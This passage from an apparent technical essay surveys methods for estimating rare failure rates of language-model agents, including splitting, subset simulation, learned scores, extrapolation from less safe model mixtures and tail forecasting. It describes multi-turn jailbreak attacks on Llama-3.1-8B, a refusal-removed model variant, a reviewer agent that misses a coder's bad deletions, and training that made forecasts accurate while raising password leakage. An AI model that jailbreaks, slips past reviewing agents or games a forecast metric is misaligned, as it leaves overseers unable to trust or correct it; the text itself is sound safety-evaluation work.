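Splitting also can't reach scenarios that weren't in the first round, because every later copy keeps its parent's scenario. In the earlier example, where one scenario in a thousand is dangerous, a first round of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios has a 37% chance of including no dangerous ones. If that happens, the fourth round will contain no failures. A tester who applies the rule of three to that round will get an upper bound of 0.001 × 3/1,000, or 3 in a million, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

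Subset simulation uses the same product of conditional rates but changes the inputs instead of branching a running process. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how often earthquakes would make structures fail. After each round, the tester keeps the highest-scoring inputs and makes small changes to them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each possibility in proportion to its probability.

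In one step of the walk for the database team, the program would take a job that has reached the current level and change one feature, for instance by making a backup pending when the job starts. If 10% of real jobs start with a pending backup and 90% don't, the program accepts this change with probability 1/9. It would always accept the opposite change. This rule keeps common jobs common in the walk. If the program accepts the change, it runs the new job, which replaces the old one if its score is at or above the current level. Otherwise the program counts the old job again, with its old score, so the walk never drops below the level.

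Testers need to know only how common the new job is relative to the old one, but that still requires a usage log or another source. Successive jobs in the walk are similar or identical, so these samples are dependent too. Helal and Elvira (2025) warn in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that too few samples at a level can make the estimate very inaccurate.

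Whether splitting or subset simulation works better depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) estimates how often aircraft would come closer together than the rules allow. The main uncertainty was in the aircraft's starting positions, because a drone's sensors measure the positions of other traffic imprecisely. If flights then follow nearly fixed paths, restarting from the same position ten times gives nearly the same flight each time, so splitting is no better than direct sampling. Subset simulation varies the starting positions, using the distance between aircraft as the score, and in some cases it reduced the number of samples by a factor of ten or more.

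For the database team, the risk of failure comes from both the job and unlucky tokens, so testers could alternate between the methods, or at least give each of the first 1,000 rollouts a different scenario.

### RARETRAP and long answers

Eshra and colleagues' RARETRAP method applies subset simulation to language models' prompts. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, so that a small change in the numbers gives a related prompt. The main severity score is the length of the model's answer, and a failure is an answer that exceeds a set length and wastes computing time.

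For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the limit was 6,000 tokens. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts got answers of at least 492 tokens. The next two levels were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and in the last round 23.3% of answers reached 6,000. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. Each round after the first needed 900 new answers, bringing the total to 3,700. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found fewer than one answer that long on average.

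For the ten models with public weights, the researchers used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so the estimates exclude every failure that occurs only under random sampling. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with the vendors' ordinary random sampling, so those estimates mix variation between prompts with variation between answers to the same prompt. The method can still be valid with random sampling if the program keeps each answer's original score, but it is less efficient, because a prompt that got one long answer by chance may not get another.

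Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. Answer length is also an unusually convenient score because an answer must pass 2,000 tokens before reaching 6,000, while a lost table may have no such intermediate stage.

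### SCARCE and learned scores

When no natural score exists, testers can try to learn one from examples of failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to convert each case into a list of numbers, then measures how close it is to known failures. Its first test used slightly altered images of handwritten digits that a classifier might misread. Direct sampling put the average error rate at about 4.03 in 1,000. Subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000 with a conventional score, while the learned scores came within about 0.01 in 1,000 of the correct rate for a typical image. The learned scores' average absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional score's, but they needed around 50% more samples.

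The researchers then tested the method on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its safety rules. One language model attacked Llama-3.1-8B over up to 20 turns, and the score came from the internal activity of a third model that judged the answers. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

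The jailbreaks also weren't rare in the experiment: 5% to 25% of attacks succeeded. The researchers made them rare by assuming that, for example, one user in a thousand is an attacker, and multiplying the success rate by 0.001. That is a reasonable way to describe a population of users, but it doesn't test whether the method can find a failure that almost never happens. Converting the score into a jailbreak rate also required labelled examples. When the researchers switched to another style of attack without new labels, the error was about 42%.

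SCARCE's mathematical guarantee is easy to misinterpret. Under its assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. This limits overestimates, but the database owner mainly needs protection against underestimates. An estimate of 30 in 10,000 would justify rejecting the team, but the guarantee can't justify approving it, however low the estimate is.

### Random walks through text

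*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample outputs while keeping the prompt fixed. At each step, a program cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The program always accepts the new text if its score is higher. If the score is lower by d, the program accepts it with probability exp(−b × d), where b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. Because the model writes each ending, its token probabilities cancel, and the researchers can correct for the bias toward high scores using the scores alone. They combine chains with different values of b to recover the original distribution.

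*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, looking for completions that were extremely hard to read. Generating about 8 million partly rewritten texts took roughly as much computation as 4.2 million direct samples and reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Its summary for general readers mentions properties that occur once in a hundred trillion texts. Many of the strangest texts repeated a syllable over and over, yet the model assigned them a high probability.

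Direct sampling can't check rates that low. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their own size, and the researchers think those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on single-token events like those in their own tests, using ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small. They scored each text by the probability the model gave the token during generation. The method worked for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000, but its estimate was about a third too low for one at 1 in 87,000. For three events between 1 in 560,000 and 1 in 69 million, it never found the token, so its estimates were zero.

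This comparison was somewhat harsh. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, used the same settings for every event, and evaluated 128,000 texts per event instead of 8 million. A longer or better-tuned walk might have found some of the missing tokens. But they note that such walks can pass the standard convergence check without finding the event, so a tester who didn't know the true probability could have accepted the estimate of zero.

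None of these studies involved a team of language-model agents. Before relying on splitting, the database testers could try it on a near miss that occurs in about 1 in 200 rollouts. Five thousand ordinary rollouts, costing $10,000, would contain about 25 of these near misses and give a direct estimate to compare with the one from splitting. A large disagreement would reveal a bad score or an incomplete snapshot, although agreement wouldn't prove that real deletions develop the same way.

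## Extrapolating from conditions in which failures are common

Extrapolation is a way to estimate the failure rate in normal use when measuring it directly would take too much testing. Testers measure the rate under conditions where failures are common, find a regular pattern in how it falls as conditions approach normal use, and extend that pattern to normal use. Unlike direct sampling, this method depends entirely on an assumption about how the failure rate under one condition relates to the rate under another.

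The coding agent that chooses between "archived", "kept" and "dropped" writes "dropped" once in 76 draws at temperature 2 and once in 263 at temperature 1.5. A tester who plots the logarithm of the rate against the temperature, and extends a straight line to temperature 1, gets 1 in 910. A tester who plots it against 1 divided by the temperature gets 1 in 3,200. The true rate is 1 in 3,400. Both lines pass exactly through the two measured points, so the measurements can't show which one to use. The softmax formula supports the second plot, because it divides every score by the temperature, but no such formula exists for a whole team of agents.

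### Mixing in a less safe model

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more common, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with the failure. Logit path extrapolation, which Reichherzer and colleagues credit to Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri, instead mixes the model with a less safe variant of itself. If m is the variant's share, each token's score (logit) becomes

mixed score = (1 − m) × original score + m × less safe score

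Suppose the less safe variant gives "dropped" a score of 8 instead of 0 and leaves the other two words unchanged.

| Share of the less safe variant | Probability of "dropped" |
|---|---|
| 0 (the original model) | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 460 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 46.8% |

Where failures are rare, each step multiplies the rate by about 7.3, so the logarithm of the rate follows a nearly straight line. A line through the points at 0.5 and 0.75 gives 1 in 2,800 for the original model, which is about 20% too high. A line through the points at 0.75 and 1 gives 1 in 800, more than four times too high. The trend flattens as the rate approaches 100%, so a line fitted there is too shallow and overestimates the original model's rate.

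For a single token, the mixing formula guarantees that the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly, but the failure rate of a whole answer need not follow a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri mixed Qwen 3 4B with a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They observed a roughly straight trend for mixtures in which fewer than half the answers complied with the harmful request, so they fitted the line only to those mixtures.

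Their headline result, a saving of up to 30 times in rollouts, is for ranking requests, not for estimating rates accurately. They took harmful requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100 and asked which of these it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The score was the chance that a request from the answered group got a higher estimate than one from the refused group. A method whose estimates were all 100 times too low would score just as well, because the order of the requests would be the same. The result can help someone decide which requests to investigate, but the database owner needs to know whether the rate is above or below 1 in 10,000 and can't learn that from a ranking.

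### A rate and a slope from one batch

Reichherzer and colleagues measured the accuracy of their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). ALE starts from a base model and a version of it with safety fine-tuning, and varies the token probabilities along the direction in which fine-tuning changed them. A parameter α sets the position along that direction, with −1 giving the fine-tuned model and 0 the base model. Positive values move further away from the fine-tuned model, which makes the failure that fine-tuning suppressed more common.

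The method first generates 128 answers at each of a range of settings and measures how far their token probabilities have moved from the base model's, which doesn't require a judge to look at the answers. From the shape of that curve, a program picks the highest setting at which the failure rate still seems to follow a straight trend.

In the paper's main example, the line of code that compares secret tokens, the program picked α = 4.5. There, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed, or 12.1%. A line also needs a slope, and one batch is enough to estimate it. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so its relative growth is the average of their relative growth rates, weighted by how often each text occurs. Sampled failures already occur with those weights. For each one, the program computes from the token probabilities how fast the text's log-probability changes with α,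 and the average over the failures is the slope s of the log-rate. The estimate at any other setting is then

rate at α = 0.121 × exp(s × (α − 4.5))

If s were 1.6, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 11,000 for the base model and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned one. Extrapolating this far makes the estimates sensitive to the slope. A 10% steeper slope would halve the base model's estimated rate and divide the fine-tuned model's by 2.4.

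The researchers compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, each a pairing of a model version and a coding task with at least five observed failures. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, and some of the rates were only a few in 100,000. Fitting a line to four settings, with the same number of judged rollouts, was less accurate. On the 32 targets where both methods gave an answer, its typical error was a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. Moving the batch one unit closer to saturation also made ALE less accurate. The estimates shifted upward, and only 6 of 35 stayed within a factor of three.

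ALE reduces the number of judged rollouts much more than the total number of rollouts. On the 29 targets with short expressions, it needed 14,300 judged rollouts, while an importance sampling method that searched for its proposal with judged rollouts needed 56,100. Including unjudged rollouts, the totals were 50,200 for ALE and 56,100 for the importance sampling method. The database team would save little money from judging fewer rollouts, because a program judges them almost for free and each rollout costs $2 whether or not it is judged. A scan of 1,664 to 2,944 rollouts, as in most of the paper's cases, plus one batch of 1,024, would cost between $5,400 and $7,900. Like importance sampling, ALE needs token probabilities from both versions of the coder's model.

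### When the less safe model fails differently

A critic of logit path extrapolation gave an example of how it could underestimate a failure rate. A model calls users "numbskull" once in a million conversations and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe variant says "numbskull" often and almost never says "buffoon". As the testers mix in more of the variant, only "numbskull" becomes common. Extending the trend back to the original model gives an insult rate of about 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 times that.

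Extrapolation underestimates rare failure rates when a system has several kinds of failure and each follows its own straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their total then follows a curve that bends upward, and a line tangent to that curve where failures are common lies below it everywhere else. Saturation pushes the estimate up instead. The two errors can cancel, so a good match in one test doesn't prove that the trend was straight.

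The critic proposed limiting how much more likely the mixture can make any token than the original model does, so that "numbskull" can't crowd out everything else. The reply was that this is really a way to choose a proposal for importance sampling. The critic agreed, but thought the cap might also help extrapolation if the trend stayed straight, which nobody in the exchange had tested.

ALE's results are a partial answer to the objection. The same batch can also give an importance sampling estimate, by reweighting the failures instead of using their slope. Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two on 12 targets in which the model wrote whole functions, and the better method depended on whether amplification had produced the same failing programs as the target model. Five of the targets show the pattern:

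| Direct rate | Share of the target's failures also seen under amplification | Slope estimate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1 in 260 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 5,300 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting can't count programs that never appeared, so its estimates were off by up to a factor of 77 when coverage was low. The slope was more accurate than reweighting in those cases, but less accurate when coverage was nearly complete. Coverage is unknown until someone has collected the rare failures directly, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

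The slope's success at low coverage may well have been luck. The second and third rows come from the same task, writing a function that reads a data file, after eight and nine steps of training to load the file safely. Every failing program in those direct counts loaded the file safely and failed the test only because it didn't catch an error. Amplification rarely produced such programs, so the slope came almost entirely from other programs. The resulting estimate of the failure rate was nearly right after eight steps but about eight times too low after nine.

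### Forecasting the worst scenario

Another kind of extrapolation leaves the model alone and extends a trend across scenarios. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the fixed-scenario rate p(s) of each input in a test set and forecast the highest such rate among many more inputs. They convert each rate into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p(s))

and assume that, among the highest scores,

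log(share of inputs with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they find the score that 1/n of inputs should exceed and convert it back into a rate. Extreme value theory partly supports this method, because the highest values from many different distributions follow such a line.

In practice, the relation means that the worst rate's exponent shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in inputs. If the factor is a half, the forecasts might run as follows:

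| Number of scenarios | Failure rate of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester with 1,000 scenarios could thus predict that some scenario fails one time in ten, even if none of the 1,000 fails that often. But the owner's failure rate p is an average over all scenarios, and in this example it is only about 1 in 200,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which is closer to what the owner wants to know.

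The main test used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. Together, the average error and these percentages suggest that a minority of forecasts were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

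The test reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. For most experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, a shortcut the database team can't use because it has no such sentence. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost $200,000 and would still not measure the failure rates of scenarios that fail less than about once in 100 rollouts. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the rates for 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests. From these they reliably forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, but only for single answers from one model at a time.

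### When the tail doesn't continue

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of these forecasts into three parts. The first is noise in the ten highest scores, which makes forecasts slightly too high under the usual settings. The second is curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off. The third comes from a rare kind of input that the test set doesn't contain.

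That last error is the hardest to fix because nothing in the data shows that inputs are missing. If a test of the database team misses the one dangerous scenario in a thousand, the ten highest scores all come from safe scenarios, and a line can still fit them very well.

Forecasts made from real prompts had serious errors. Schwarzer and Niekum gave eleven models user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts, a smaller test set than Jones and colleagues used. At the deployment size that was worst for each model, the forecasts were too low for all eleven, which is the dangerous direction. The typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no steady trend by model size.

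The proposed solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. During training, a program repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large imitation deployment, makes the forecast, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a gridworld, where an agent walks across a grid and avoids traps, the factor was 14, about the same as the 15 from training the agent to do the task better.

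A model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score. In their first runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so the researchers don't count those results as evidence. A gentler version cut the squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

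This could be useful to a developer who expects to forecast the same model's risk many times. It doesn't help the database testers judge the team they already have, and a retrained coder would be a new system that needs its own test.

### How interaction could bend the trend

No published study appears to have tested any of these extrapolations on a team of agents. Reichherzer and colleagues used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their procedure would work for any pass-or-fail test, including one with many turns, but they measured single answers. With several agents, there are more reasons why a trend might not stay straight.

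Extrapolation can give the wrong rate if an agent changes its behavior when failures become common, as the database team's reviewer might. Suppose the original coder attempts a bad deletion in 2 of every 10,000 rollouts, and the reviewer, who has come to trust it, misses half of them. The team then fails in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. The testers mix in a careless coder, which attempts bad deletions so often that the reviewer starts checking every command and misses only 5%. The failure rates measured in that range can fit a straight line perfectly, but extending the line to the original team gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The extrapolated rate could also be too high if the number of bad commands overwhelms the reviewer, since it may then miss most of them during the test but few in normal use.

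When errors spread from agent to agent, a trend can break more sharply. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) models each error as reaching β further recipients, with checks catching a share τ of the copies. In the simplest case, errors die out only if τ is above 1 − 1/β, which is 90% when β is 10. Just above that threshold, small changes in τ have large effects. One error leads to 2.5 errors in total if checks catch 94% of copies, 5 if they catch 92%, and 10 if they catch 91%. Below 90%, errors keep spreading until there are no new agents to reach, so a trend from one side of the threshold cannot be extrapolated to the other.

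Who reads whose messages also affects the threshold. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through a team, using an adoption rate, a recovery rate and a matrix of connections. Its equation implies that a small outbreak grows when the adoption rate times the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds the recovery rate. That eigenvalue is 2 if three agents all read each other and 0 if messages only go down a chain, so letting the reviewer write back to the planner can change whether a small outbreak grows. In the paper's experiments, errors quickly saturated highly connected teams and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. *Contagion Networks* (2026) describes a similar switch, from being suppressed to cascading, for preferences that spread between agents.

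Communication can suppress errors as well as spread them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, had 40 agents search for a hidden answer and share which guesses they had ruled out. Their theory predicts a critical number of contacts per agent, above which wrong guesses die out faster than they multiply. For a fault-finding task based on aircraft collision software, the theory's simplified formula puts this number at about 11. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely, but language-model agents matched it only in part. Some didn't talk to their neighbours, and some went along with the group. Testers therefore can't assume that there is no threshold or rely on a formula to locate it.

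### Checking the trend

Suppose the database testers replace the coder with mixtures that are 40%, 50% and 60% less safe, run each 1,000 times, and see 10, 32 and 100 failures. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these failure rates gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original team. The test costs $6,000. If that estimate is right, 3,000 direct rollouts of the original team for the same price would have a 74% chance of showing no failures.

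Even if the trend is exactly straight, chance variation in the three counts leaves a 95% interval from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1,700. The owner's limit is in the middle of that interval. More rollouts would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show whether the trend bends outside the measured range.

Intermediate points can reveal a bend in the trend. Before running a 20% mixture, the testers should write down the failure rate predicted by the line, 1 in 1,000. At that rate, ten thousand rollouts, costing $20,000, would contain about 10 failures. If they contain 50, the trend has already bent. At every mixture, the testers should also record separately how often the coder attempts a bad deletion and how often the reviewer misses one. If the reviewer's miss rate climbs as the coder gets more careful, the team's failure rate won't stay on the line, and the testers may see this in the separate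 rates long before they see it in the total number of failures.

The last part of the extrapolation, from 20% to the original team, matters most, and only direct rollouts can test it. In the reviewer example, the extrapolated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A held-out test of 10,000 unmodified rollouts would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. Only the full zero-failure test would reduce that chance to 5%, and if that test shows no failures, the owner no longer needs the extrapolation.

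Extrapolation is more useful for choosing which test to run. If the extrapolated failure rate is 30 in 10,000, the testers can run 2,000 direct rollouts for $4,000, expect about six failures, and reject the team on evidence that doesn't depend on the extrapolation. If the extrapolated rate is 1 in 100,000, a zero-failure test is probably worth its $60,000, because a team with that rate would pass about three times in four.
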